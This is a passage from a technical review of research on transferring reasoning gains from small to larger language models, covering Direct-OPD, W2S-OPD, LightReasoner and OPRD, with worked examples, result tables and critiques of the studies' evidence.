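Here *a* is the model's answer, *b* the correct one, and ε a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and passed the best of its 16 attempts before training. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems, which faded on ten-step ones. Reversing the reward, so that a right answer earned 0 and a wrong one 1, made performance collapse, as expected with a gap of −1.

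The experiment shows that random rewards don't improve mathematical ability in general. It is weaker support for the claim that memory, rather than a useful habit, produced the gains on MATH, because long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in more ways than being new to the model, and the model's usual habits may not help with it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues also found that the official chat format, a fixed wrapper around each question, sharply lowered the untrained Qwen base models' scores on MATH. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought Qwen2.5-Math 7B back to its score without that format.

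Later studies have not settled how much each cause contributes. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that none of its training datasets appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math, and attributes the effect of clipping under random rewards mainly to a change in how varied the model's choices are. A list of sources cannot rule out copies of the same problems elsewhere on the web, though, and test problems could have leaked even if the training datasets were clean. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identified layers in Qwen models that seem to switch them from reasoning to recall. But it counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes that memory explains the improvement.

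These findings are also relevant to the experiments with reasoning traces, because Yuan and colleagues' 7B student was the same Qwen2.5-Math model. Its gains on MATH may partly reflect better recall of problems it had already been trained on. Memorization is a less likely explanation for its gains on Minerva, where the model could complete hardly any of the questions.

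## Transferring the change that reinforcement learning made in a small model

Reinforcement learning on a large model takes a lot of compute because the model has to write every attempt. Yuan and colleagues avoided much of that computation by fine-tuning large models on the traces of small ones that had already gone through reinforcement learning. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also begins with reinforcement learning on a small model, but the large model learns from the difference between the small model's token probabilities before and after that training, not from the small model's text. The team, from Tsinghua University and ByteDance, calls the method Direct-OPD.

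### The student writes and the teacher corrects

Direct-OPD builds on the on-policy distillation method that *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) introduced for language models. A student fine-tuned on a teacher's solutions is trained only to continue text that the teacher wrote, but on a test it has to continue its own text, including its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student therefore writes the solutions used for training. At every position, the teacher computes the probability of each possible next token given the student's text so far, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

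The signal for a token is

$$\log q(\text{token}) - \log p(\text{token})$$

where *q* is the teacher's probability and *p* the student's. It is positive when the teacher considers the token more likely than the student does, as *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains. If the student gives a token 60% and the teacher gives it 40%, the signal is log(0.4/0.6) = −0.41, and training makes the token less likely. A program that checks final answers provides one verdict for a whole solution, whereas the teacher provides a signal for every token and needs no reference answer. To save computation, developers usually compare only the token that the student wrote or its few likeliest candidates, according to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026). Feng's team used the 16 likeliest.

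The signal disappears only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so the student is trained to match the teacher even if the teacher is worse. R1-Distill-7B, which DeepSeek fine-tuned on traces from its reasoning model R1, scored 56.7% on AIME 2024. Feng and colleagues trained it by on-policy distillation towards JustRL-1.5B, a smaller model of the same kind that had been trained with reinforcement learning and scored 51.3%. The student's score fell to about 50%.

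Burns and colleagues' students could beat their teachers partly because a label doesn't determine how the student arrives at an answer. A student trained to match a full set of probabilities at every position has much less freedom. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, point out that a small model's final behaviour combines what it learned in reinforcement learning, what it already preferred, and the limits of its size. A student that matches this behaviour copies all three. The training curve may not reveal a problem, since *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that students of badly matched teachers can collapse while training converges normally.

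### Recovering the reward from two copies of the small model

Feng's team wanted to keep only what the small model had learned in reinforcement learning. Their argument starts from a version of reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the starting model. If π₀ is the starting policy, *r*(*y*) the reward for response *y*, and β the strength of the penalty, training looks for the policy π that maximises

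$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

The logarithm is large when the new policy makes a response much more likely than the old one did, so the model has to earn each change with reward. The best policy has a simple form. Define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

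$$\beta\log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The last factor, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π is from π\*. It is zero if the two are equal and positive otherwise, so π\* is the best policy. Rearranging its definition gives

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} = \frac{r(y)}{\beta} - \log Z$$

The left side depends only on the model's probabilities before and after training. The right side is the reward multiplied by a constant, plus an amount that is the same for every response to a given problem. Anyone with both copies of the model can therefore rank responses to a problem by reward, without the reference answers used to compute it. Direct preference optimization uses the same identity, but Feng's team apply it in the opposite direction.

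Suppose a small model gives the right answer to a problem 20% of the time and one wrong answer 80% of the time. The reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one, and β is 0.5. Training multiplies the weight of the right answer by *e*², or about 7.4, and after rescaling the model is right 65% of the time. The log-ratios are log(0.65/0.20) = 1.18 for the right answer and log(0.35/0.80) = −0.82 for the wrong one. They differ by 2, which is the difference in reward divided by β.

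Direct-OPD uses this log-ratio, which the paper calls the policy shift, as the student's reward. A second penalty, of strength α, holds the student near its own starting policy π_S. The best student policy then has the same form as before:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_S(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y)}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

A student that already solves the example problem 70% of the time would drop to 65% if it imitated the trained small model. With the policy shift as its reward and α = 1, the student would reach about 94%.

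Real training doesn't satisfy the derivation's assumptions. Feng's team set the penalty to zero when they ran reinforcement learning on their own small models, so the formula has no finite solution and the log-ratio depends on how far training had gone when they stopped. *Waypoint-OPD* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same signal without assuming that training reaches the ideal policy. The derivation is a good reason to try the log-ratio, but only experiments can show whether it is a useful reward.

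### One token with numbers

A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. Feng's team use each token's log-ratio as an immediate reward for that token and ignore the token's effect on later ones. This is a shortcut, because the best choice at one position can depend on what follows. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) describes token-level distillation in general as short-sighted for this reason.

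Suppose the student is solving the earlier problem about John's roommates and has just written "John has". The student usually continues with "2", the start of the correct 2 × 10 + 5, or with "10", the start of the mistaken 10 + 5. The made-up probabilities below show how the two methods differ when α = 1.

| Next token | Student at the start | Small model before training | Small model after training | Student after imitation | Student after Direct-OPD |
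|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "2" | 60% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| "10" | 30% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 13% |
| Others | 10% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 7% |

Reinforcement learning doubled the small model's probability of writing "2", so that token's reward is log 2 = +0.69. The reward for "10" is log(40/60) = −0.41, and the reward for the other tokens is zero. Multiplying the student's probabilities by these ratios gives 60 × 2 = 120 for "2", 30 × ⅔ = 20 for "10" and 10 × 1 = 10 for the other tokens. The total is 150, so the student's probability of writing "2" becomes 120/150, or 80%.

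The trained small model is still worse than the student, so imitating it would lower the student's probability of writing "2" from 60% to 40%. But the change in the small model is in the right direction. A larger α would make the student change less. At α = 2, its probability of writing "2" would rise to about 71%.

The comparison only works if both small models and the student divide text into the same tokens, which limits the choice of models. The difference between the small models doesn't have to come from reinforcement learning. *On-Policy Delta Distillation* (Heo, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) uses the difference between a reasoning model and its base model, and *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) contrasts a stronger and a weaker small model.

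### Gains on AIME

The main experiments used the change from R1-Distill-1.5B to JustRL-1.5B. Reinforcement learning had raised this small model's score from 28.5% to 51.3% on AIME 2024 and from 24.0% to 37.5% on AIME 2025. Feng and colleagues transferred the change to three student models.

| Student | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after | AIME 2025, before | AIME 2025, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
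| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3% | 58.3% | 36.8% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5% | 77.6% | 65.6% | 68.8% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7% | 63.1% | 40.5% | 48.8% |

Two of these cases are weak-to-strong, judged by test scores. Qwen3-4B and R1-Distill-7B scored higher than the trained small model on both tests before learning from it, and both improved further. Qwen3-1.7B, which has the largest gain on AIME 2024 and features in the paper's abstract, is barely larger than its teacher and started slightly below it on both tests, but ended above it.

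On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B's gain of 5.1 points amounts to about one and a half of the 30 problems, and R1-Distill-7B's 6.4 points to about two. The models attempted each problem 32 times, which makes the scores more stable than these small differences suggest. When Park and colleagues resampled their models' answers to AIME 2024, with 16 attempts per problem, a single model's score had a standard deviation of 1.1 to 1.5 points. The gains are therefore unlikely to be due to luck in the attempts, but a different set of 30 problems could still give a different result. Feng's team also compared training settings by their scores on AIME 2024 and 2025, so the reported gains may be somewhat too high.

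The second pair of small models was Nemotron-1.5B before and after a reinforcement learning method called QuestA. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a strict weak-to-strong test. On AIME 2024, the small model scored 61.8% before QuestA, already above both students, and 72.5% after. With this pair, Qwen3-1.7B rose from 48.3% to 59.0%, and R1-Distill-7B from 56.3% to 61.2%. These gains of 10.7 and 4.9 points are close to the 10.0 and 6.4 points from the much weaker JustRL pair, which suggests that the small model's final score matters less than what changed during its training.

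The students don't seem to have improved by imitating the small models. For the Qwen3 students, the overlap between the student's 16 most likely tokens and those of the trained small model stayed comparatively low throughout training. In ordinary on-policy distillation, this overlap usually rises when training succeeds.

Direct-OPD still depends on reference answers. Programs used them to reward the small models during reinforcement learning, and Direct-OPD transfers the resulting change to the student, which trains on problems without answers. The method therefore extends the use of existing supervision, but it would not supply a reward for problems that nobody can check.

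Hou and colleagues, who developed a rival method, independently compared Direct-OPD with ordinary on-policy distillation for three larger students. Their small model was Qwen3-4B with its long reasoning mode off. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on seven sets of competition problems from 24.8% to 56.1%.

| Student | Before training | On-policy distillation | Direct-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|
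| Qwen3-8B | 26.0% | 51.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 27.3% | 56.2% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.0% | 51.2% | 56.0% |

Direct-OPD was better in all three cases, although only the 14B student outperformed the small model. Memorised test problems can't explain the improvement, because Direct-OPD also raised the 8B student from 18.3% to 57.4% on AIME 2026, which was held after the Qwen3 models were released.

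The trained small model was about twice as accurate as the students, so these were not weak-to-strong transfers by score. Park and colleagues warn that training a Qwen3 model to write longer answers may partly restore the reasoning mode that the researchers had switched off, which makes the size of the gains harder to interpret. When they used the base versions of the models, reinforcement learning raised the 8B student's score on AIME 2024 only from 12.7% to an average of 20.0% during training.

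### Comparison with reinforcement learning on the student

Feng and colleagues also compared two ways of improving R1-Distill-7B. They either trained it directly with reinforcement learning, or trained R1-Distill-1.5B for the same number of steps and transferred the change to the 7B model. They saved a copy of the small model every 300 steps, up to step 1,500, and ran a separate transfer from each copy.

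For the same number of steps, the transfers gave the 7B model higher accuracy on AIME 2025 than direct reinforcement learning. The paper's chart shows that the transfers from step 600 onwards were also more accurate for the same elapsed time. The copy from step 300 carried a weaker signal.

The small model's 1,500 steps took about 160 hours on 32 A100 processors, while the 7B model's took about 320 hours. The transfer added about four hours on eight processors. If both reinforcement learning runs used 32 processors, the small-model route took about 5,150 processor-hours in total, about half the 10,240 needed for the direct route. The paper's headline figure of four hours on eight processors for Qwen3-1.7B is much lower because it leaves out training JustRL-1.5B, which another group had already done. That figure is the relevant one for a developer who already has a suitable pair of small models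 or wants to improve many students with the same pair.

In a smaller comparison, using Qwen3 models with reasoning mode off, the transfer only matched direct reinforcement learning. After 100 steps on the 1.7B model, the transfer brought the 4B model to 63.5% on AIME 2025, the same score as direct training.

Other groups have found that direct reinforcement learning works better. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) used a 0.5B model trained with reinforcement learning to teach larger models. Training the student directly with reinforcement learning gave higher scores than every variant with a weak teacher, and the paper concludes that the benefit of such transfers is that one trained small model can teach a whole family of students.

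Park and colleagues compared the methods over 150 training steps on Qwen3-8B, with a partly trained Qwen3-4B as the small model. The 8B model started at 25.6% on AIME 2024, below the small model's 42.5%, so this was not weak-to-strong by score either. Over five checkpoints, the 8B model averaged 35.0% with Direct-OPD and 46.6% with direct reinforcement learning. Direct-OPD also did worse on two sets of generated puzzles.

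This is a serious objection, but the two comparisons differ in important ways. Feng's team counted steps of reinforcement learning on the small model and then added a transfer that took little compute, whereas Park's team counted steps on the student. An average over checkpoints also favors methods that improve early. Park's team seem to have let the student write up to 20,480 tokens per solution in every method's training, about ten times the length that worked best for Feng's team. They were also testing Direct-OPD against a method of their own, which rewards the student with reference answers and uses the small model's change only to strengthen updates in the same direction. That method reached 66.9%, so where reference answers are available for the student too, combining them with the small model's change may be better than using either alone.

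### Applying several changes in a row

If a policy shift is a reward, a student should be able to learn from several shifts. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B for 300 steps with the JustRL pair, then for 300 more with the QuestA pair. They report that the gains accumulated and conclude that a student can combine abilities from different reinforcement learning runs.

The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of a second ability from the benefit of more training. Doing so would require a control student trained on one pair for all 600 steps. The student started the second stage at about 58% on AIME 2024, well below the trained QuestA model's 72.5%, so the second stage was ordinary learning from a better model.

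Another approach is to chain models of increasing size, so that each student becomes the teacher of the next. Burns and colleagues had found that this could help on chess puzzles, but in *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* it slightly lowered the results of on-policy distillation. A 7B student peaked at 72.7% when it learned directly from the 0.5B model and at 70.0% to 71.3% when it learned through intermediate models. The chain didn't help even though the intermediate models were better at the task. A 1.5B model that had learned from the 0.5B model scored 53.0%, compared with its teacher's 39.8%, but a 3B student learned slightly less from it than from the 0.5B model. Chaining also didn't help when the researchers transferred the small model's change instead of its final behaviour.

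### Solution length and the strength of the penalty

The log-ratio is a meaningful reward only for text that the small models can judge well. Feng and colleagues found that the length of the student's training solutions matters for this reason. They normally cut these solutions off after 2,048 tokens, although they allowed almost 32,000 on the test. After 40 steps with the 2,048-token limit, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 48.8% over AIME 2024 and 2025, up from about 42.6% before training. With a limit of about 6,000 tokens it averaged 45.6%, so raising the limit roughly halved the gain.

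The short limit still affected how the student wrote long solutions. The team measured how strongly the student's likely tokens agreed with the small model's change along 64 long texts, and found an effect up to about 16,000 tokens. Training with 6,000 tokens moved the student further in that direction but led to worse answers. The team thinks this is because small models judge late parts of a long solution badly, since the text there is unlike what they would write. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* supports this with evidence from ordinary distillation. When a teacher continued solutions that a student had begun, the teacher's accuracy fell quickly towards the student's as the student's part grew longer.

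If the penalty α is too strong, the student can't follow the small model's change. If it is too weak, the student drifts towards text that both small models consider very unlikely, where the log-ratio is mostly noise. Suppose reinforcement learning by chance raised a token's probability from 0.0001% to 0.01%. The small model would still almost never write it, but the token's reward is log 100 = 4.6, nearly seven times the reward for "2" in the roommates example. A student that learns to produce such tokens earns more reward without solving more problems. In the experiments, a higher average reward sometimes went with better test scores and sometimes with worse ones.

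The best α differed between pairs, and nobody can calculate it in advance because it depends on how strongly reinforcement learning changed the small model. Feng's team therefore adjust it during training. They raise α by 1% when the average reward on the student's text is positive and lower it by 1% when the average is negative, keeping α between 0.5 and 2.5. This pushes the average reward towards zero, which is a sensible precaution, but the developer can't tell from it whether the student is improving.

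Dropping most of the signal can work better than using all of it. *Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling* (2026) kept the reward only at the 10% of positions in each solution where the two small models' probabilities differed most. The measure weights each change by the amount of probability involved, so a rare token like the one above counts for little. The students did better than with the full signal in seven of eight settings and equally well in the eighth. Hou and colleagues weakened the signal at positions where the early and late halves of the small model's training moved its probabilities in different directions, and removed it where the directions were opposite. This added 1.6 to 2.2 points to Direct-OPD's average scores on competition mathematics.

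Selecting positions doesn't help when reinforcement learning taught the small model a habit that is irrelevant to the task. The policy shift contains every change that training made, including changes in answer length. On a puzzle about rotating coloured cubes, Park and colleagues found that training had made the small model's answers much shorter. When they used its policy shift to guide an 8B student with their method, the student's answers became shorter too, and its score levelled off at 52.5%. They then measured the policy shift from step 30 of training, when the small model's answers had already become shorter, and the student reached 89.5%.

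## Supervising a larger model with the difference between two smaller ones

Direct-OPD rewarded the student for following the change that reinforcement learning had made in a small model. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (W2S-OPD), from a team at the University of Maryland, Microsoft Research and MBZUAI, works with any two small models as long as one is better than the other. It adds the difference between their predictions to the student's starting predictions and trains the student to match the result.

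A language model gives every possible next token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. W2S-OPD builds its target from the scores *z* of three models:

$$\text{target} = \text{softmax}\big(z_{\text{student}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{better}} - z_{\text{worse}})\big)$$

The student's scores come from a frozen copy made before training, and α sets the weight of the difference. Training then works as in other on-policy distillation, except that this target replaces a teacher's probabilities.

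Suppose there are only two possible next tokens and α is 1.

| | Score of first token | Score of second token | Probability of first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 1.0 | 1.5 | 38% |
| Better small model | 0.5 | 0.0 | 62% |
| Worse small model | −0.5 | 0.5 | 27% |
| Difference between the small models | +1.0 | −0.5 | |
| Target | 2.0 | 1.0 | 73% |

A student that copied the better small model would give the first token a probability of 62%. The target is higher because the student already gave that token a higher probability than the worse small model did (38% compared with 27%), and the whole difference between the small models is added to the student's scores. If both small models make the same mistake with the same scores, the difference is zero and the target is the student's own prediction. With α = 0.5 the target would be 56%, and with α = 2 it would be 92%.

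If the pair is the same small model after and before reinforcement learning, this target is the policy that Direct-OPD would reach in the ideal case, with α here equal to one divided by Direct-OPD's penalty strength. Direct-OPD must find the balance between reward and penalty during training, whereas W2S-OPD calculates that balance in advance.

Earlier methods used the same sum to steer a large model during generation, which required running all three models for every answer. W2S-OPD needs the small models only during training. They make each training step only about 20% longer than in ordinary on-policy distillation, because most of the time is spent generating the student's answers.

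### Three kinds of pair

The student was Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off, and the team trained it for 100 steps with each kind of pair. The mathematics score averages results on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and two 2025 HMMT contests, and the code score averages results on three sets of programming problems.

| Pair | Better model, mathematics | Worse model, mathematics | Student, mathematics | Student, code |
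|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B after and before reinforcement learning | 48.8% | 14.9% | 17.0% → 51.8% | 57.6% → 60.9% |
| 4B and 0.6B, as released | 14.9% | 1.7% | 17.0% → 23.0% | 57.6% → 58.8% |
| 4B with a correct and a wrong hint | 14.9% without hints | 14.9% without hints | 17.0% → 18.4% | 57.6% → 58.7% |

The first pair gave by far the largest gain, but its better model, though only 4B, solved nearly three times as many mathematics problems after reinforcement learning as the 8B student. In *Learning beyond Teacher*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had trained this model with rewards for correct final answers, and a second 4B model with rewards for code that passed every test. Most of the student's gain therefore traces back to known answers.

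Ordinary on-policy distillation towards the same 4B model took the student to 46.5%, so using the difference added 5.3 points. This also put the student three points above its teacher, but that lead is fewer than four of the 120 problems, and more than half of it came from AIME 2024. On code, the student scored 60.9%, slightly below its teacher's 61.5%. The team also trained one student on both subjects, using the mathematics pair for mathematics questions and the code pair for code questions. It scored 52.1% on mathematics and 61.1% on code, so learning both subjects at once did not lower either score.

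The pair of released models is a much better test of weak-to-strong training because both were worse than the student on all seven tests, and neither they nor the student received reference answers during the experiment. The student still gained six points on mathematics, about a sixth of its gain from the first pair. It improved on all four contests, by 1.4 to 11.1 points. Its gain of 1.2 points on code is small enough to be chance.

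Reducing randomness evidently does little for the untrained 8B model. Park and colleagues sampled from it with much less randomness and measured 25.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 26.1% here, where the team sampled with full randomness. This is evidence against the possibility that adding the difference raises the student's score only by making its choices less erratic, without improving its mathematics.

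A change in reasoning mode is harder to rule out. Park and colleagues saw Qwen3 models mix the two modes during training, with abrupt jumps in their scores, and some of the six points could come from such a change. Qwen had also distilled the 8B model from a much larger one, so the pair may have brought out abilities that the student already had. The gain would still have some use in either case, but it would be less likely to recur with a student that has no untapped abilities.

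The team repeated the experiment with a 1.7B model as the worse one, and the student reached 21.7%. They recommend choosing the two models that are furthest apart in ability. A difference of 1.3 points between two training runs is weak evidence for this, though it makes sense that two nearly equal models would give little signal.

The third pair is one 4B model run twice, once given a correct solution and once given a wrong one in the same format. Subtracting the two sets of scores cancels the effect of simply having a hint. This pair needs a correct solution to every training problem, yet it gave the smallest gain on mathematics.

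The team's analysis of individual tokens suggests why. They took the 1% of tokens in 200 solutions that each pair favoured most and sorted them by role. With the hints, 16.4% of these tokens were in the statement of the final answer, compared with 3.8% of all tokens. Knowing the answer probably helps a model most when it writes that answer down, which teaches the student little about how to find it. With the reinforcement learning pair, the favoured tokens were nearly twice as likely as the average token to be part of planning.

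Known answers also influenced the results through the choice of α, because the team compared values of α on the same tests they used to report results. A moderate α worked best. A small one left the student behind ordinary on-policy distillation, and a large one lowered most scores.

### The student as one of the two models

A developer can also use the student itself in place of one of the small models. *LightReasoner* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the student as the better model and Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small general-purpose model without special training in mathematics, as the worse one.

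The student writes the first 128 tokens of a solution to each of 1,000 GSM8K problems. The team compares the student's probabilities with the small model's at every token and keeps only the positions where they differ strongly, about a fifth of the total. The two models' probabilities are usually similar for routine words and different at calculations and logical steps. At each position it keeps, the team divides the student's probabilities by the small model's, rescales the results and trains the student to match them. It leaves out tokens to which the student gives a very low probability.

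In the problem about John's roommates, suppose the student assigns 60% to the correct continuation "2" and 30% to the mistaken "10", while the small model assigns them 15% and 65%, respectively. Dividing the student's probabilities by the small model's gives 4 and 0.46, which normalize to a new target of about 90% for "2" and 10% for "10". Training on this target strengthens the student's existing preference for "2".

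This procedure does not check whether the student is right. If the student were equally likely to write "so" or "thus" and the small model wrote "so" nine times as often as "thus", the student would learn to write "thus" 90% of the time, for no mathematical reason. The method works only if a good model is usually right where it differs from a poor one.

The team compared it with fine-tuning the student on its own correct solutions, which requires reference answers to select them. These are the average gains over seven mathematics tests, in percentage points:

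| Student | Fine-tuning on its own correct solutions | LightReasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 7.7 | 11.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 3.0 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, instruction-trained | 0.1 | 0.1 |

For the first student, the whole process took half an hour on one processor, compared with four hours for the alternative. The method did at least as well in every case without using reference answers, which is impressive. However, the largest gain came from the 1.5B base model, and Shao and colleagues improved the 7B version of Qwen2.5-Math even with random rewards. The instruction-trained version of the 1.5B model gained almost nothing, so LightReasoner probably taught the base model what instruction training would have. The R1-Distill result is better evidence of a real improvement, because that model had already learned from long reasoning traces.

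Using the small model's disagreement to choose which steps to train on made little difference to accuracy. Training on all positions lowered the average score by only 0.2 points, although the GSM8K score fell by three points. When the team kept the selected positions but trained the student on its own text without the division, the average fell by 9.2 points. Most of the benefit thus came from pushing the student away from the small model's preferences, and the selection mainly saved computation.

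LightReasoner also needs the small model to be worse than the student. A general-purpose model of the same size as the 1.5B student worked as well as the 0.5B model, with an average gain of 12.1 points, because it was much worse at mathematics than the student. The gains shrank as Wang and colleagues replaced it with better models, and were negligible or negative when the replacement was better than the student.

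Yang and colleagues did the reverse in *Learning beyond Teacher* and used the student as the worse model. The better model was the same 4B model after reinforcement learning. Since the student is now both the starting point and the worse model, the target becomes

$$z_{\text{student}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{teacher}} - z_{\text{student}})$$

With α = 1, the target is exactly the teacher's distribution, and a larger α moves the target past the teacher in the same direction. In the two-token example, if the student started at the worse model's 27% and the teacher were at 62%, the target would be 71% with α = 1.25 and 78% with α = 1.5.

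The 4B student scored 15.4% on the four mathematics contests and its teacher 46.0%. Ordinary distillation raised the student's score to 46.5%, and α = 1.25 raised it to 48.0%. To check whether the teacher had stopped training too early, the team gave it another 100 steps of reinforcement learning. It reached 46.9%, while the student had needed only 50 steps to reach 48.0%. The student also beat its teacher on code, with 62.1% compared with 61.2%.

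With α = 1.5, training could become unstable and scores fell. The team suspects that the student learns to favour tokens whose probability rose sharply in the teacher for accidental reasons. Students trained with a larger α also wrote longer answers. As with W2S-OPD, the researchers chose α by comparing scores on the test sets, but they then kept α = 1.25 for all later experiments.

The teacher was as large as the student and three times as accurate, so this was not weak-to-strong training. The teacher had also been trained by reinforcement learning with reference answers to the same problems that the student later practised without answers. None of the team's other experiments used a teacher smaller than its student either. But the result helps to explain how W2S-OPD can exceed the better of its two small models. When a small model has made only part of an improvement, a student may still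 benefit from going further in the same direction, up to a limit that has to be found by testing.

### Speeding up the student's own reinforcement learning

Park and colleagues object that any target made from small models contains only the improvements those models achieved. In their method, On-Policy Reverse Distillation (OPRD), the student learns through reinforcement learning with reference answers, and the small model's change only adjusts the size of the student's updates.

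At each token, reinforcement learning produces a gradient *g*, a list of numbers that shows how the student's scores should move to earn more reward. The change in the small model's scores gives a direction *d* of length 1. OPRD strengthens the part of the gradient that lies along this direction:

$$\tilde{g} = g + \lambda\,(d \cdot g)\,d$$

In a simplified two-dimensional case, let *d* be (1, 0) and λ be 0.5, the value used in most of the experiments. A gradient of (3, 4) becomes (4.5, 4), and a gradient of (−3, 4) becomes (−4.5, 4), so the student moves faster along *d* whether its own rewards push it in the same direction as the small model's change or in the opposite one. A gradient of zero stays zero. The small model can therefore speed up the student's training but cannot give it a new objective. Park and colleagues prove this for the scores of a fixed response, and note that it need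 not hold for the model's parameters.

Strengthening both kinds of update was necessary. When the team strengthened only the updates that agreed with the small model, the student improved quickly, but its answers grew towards the maximum length and its scores then declined. When they strengthened only the updates that opposed the small model, the student's answers became shorter and its scores soon fell to almost zero.

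The first case can distort training. Suppose half the tokens have a gradient of +1 along the small model's direction and half have −1, so that they cancel. Strengthening only the positive half by 50% leaves an average gradient of +0.25 in that direction. This reinforces any habits the small model picked up, such as writing longer answers, even when the rewards do not support them. OPRD therefore strengthens agreeing updates from the start and phases in the opposing ones over the first 30 updates for mathematics, or the first 75 for logic puzzles.

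This schedule doesn't completely remove the length bias. On the coloured cubes puzzle, the student copied the small model's shorter answers despite it. Park and colleagues found the same problem on a second puzzle. In both cases, the remedy was to measure the small model's change from a later point in its training.

They compared OPRD with several other methods on AIME 2024 and two kinds of generated puzzle. One kind is about characters who always lie or always tell the truth, and the other is about manipulating strings of letters. In each case, an 8B student learned from a 4B model. All scores for trained students are averages over five points during training.

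| Method | Reference answers for the student's problems | AIME 2024 | Average of the three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model (teacher) | | 42.5% | 44.0% |
| Student before training | | 25.6% | 13.2% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | Yes | 46.6% | 45.4% |
| On-policy distillation | No | 46.9% | 45.7% |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's correct traces | Yes | 45.4% | 48.6% |
| Reinforcement learning that begins with the teacher's attempts | Yes | 60.5% | 54.2% |
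| Direct-OPD | No | 35.0% | 37.8% |
| W2S-OPD | No | 53.0% | 49.2% |
| OPRD | Yes | 66.9% | 60.8% |

OPRD did best overall. W2S-OPD was the best of the methods that gave the student no reference answers, and it even outperformed reinforcement learning alone. However, these averages favour methods that improve early, and Park and colleagues report that W2S-OPD levelled off near the teacher's score.

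The gap between Direct-OPD and W2S-OPD is surprising, since both aim at the same policy in theory. One likely cause is signal strength. The Direct-OPD run started with a penalty of 2.5, which corresponds to α = 0.4, while W2S-OPD used α = 1. In W2S-OPD's own tests, a small α also did worse than ordinary distillation. The gap may therefore be due more to these settings than to the methods themselves.

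The small models scored higher than the untrained student on all three tasks, so none of these results is weak-to-strong if strength is judged by starting score. For the main experiments on mathematics and puzzles, Park and colleagues took teachers from partway through reinforcement learning, so that each scored above the untrained student but below what the student could reach by itself. In one test on the puzzle about liars, they used a teacher from even earlier in training that solved only 29% of the problems, and the student reached about 88%. This is possible because training with reference answers rewards correct solutions that the small model would never have found.

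The reasoning mode may also inflate OPRD's lead on mathematics. With the ordinary Qwen3 models, OPRD averaged 51.9% on four mathematics tests, 12.5 points above the 39.4% for reinforcement learning alone. With the base versions, where Park and colleagues expected less interference from that mode, the lead shrank to 3.5 points (24.3% against 20.9%). On the logic puzzles, OPRD kept a 13-point lead with base models, so its advantage there doesn't depend on this effect.

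OPRD learns little if the student almost never succeeds, because the gradient is zero when every attempt gets the same reward. Park and colleagues saw this with a 1.7B base student and an 8B teacher on the puzzle about liars. OPRD, reinforcement learning alone and a combination of rewards with imitation all stayed below 20%, while ordinary on-policy distillation, which needs no correct attempts, reached 40.5%. They suggest a short period of fine-tuning or distillation first, so that the student solves enough problems for the rewards to be informative.

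## Training a stronger agent on a weaker agent's successes and failures

The students so far worked on problems whose text stayed the same while they wrote, but an agent's actions change what it sees next. If a shopping agent types a poor search query, the right product may never appear, however well it chooses afterwards. The gap that on-policy distillation addresses is therefore wider for agents, because a student's mistakes lead it to pages the teacher never visited. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026), this gap has shifted attention from collecting more teacher runs to guiding the student in the situations it reaches.

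Agents also tend to get their scores from a different source. On many tasks, this is the environment, meaning the website, simulator or computer system in which the agent acts. A simulated shop can compare the purchase with the request, and a software project can run its tests. The teacher then only has to supply actions. The score is still a kind of known answer, because someone had to define success in advance.

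### A 7B agent and a 13B student

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*, tried weak-to-strong training in three simulated environments. The agent buys a product that fits a written request in WebShop, carries out simple science experiments in ScienceWorld, and does household chores in AlfWorld. Expert runs averaged about 5 turns in WebShop, 14 in ScienceWorld and 10 in AlfWorld (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024, *Trial and Error*). WebShop and ScienceWorld score each run between 0 and 1, while AlfWorld gives 1 for success and 0 for failure.

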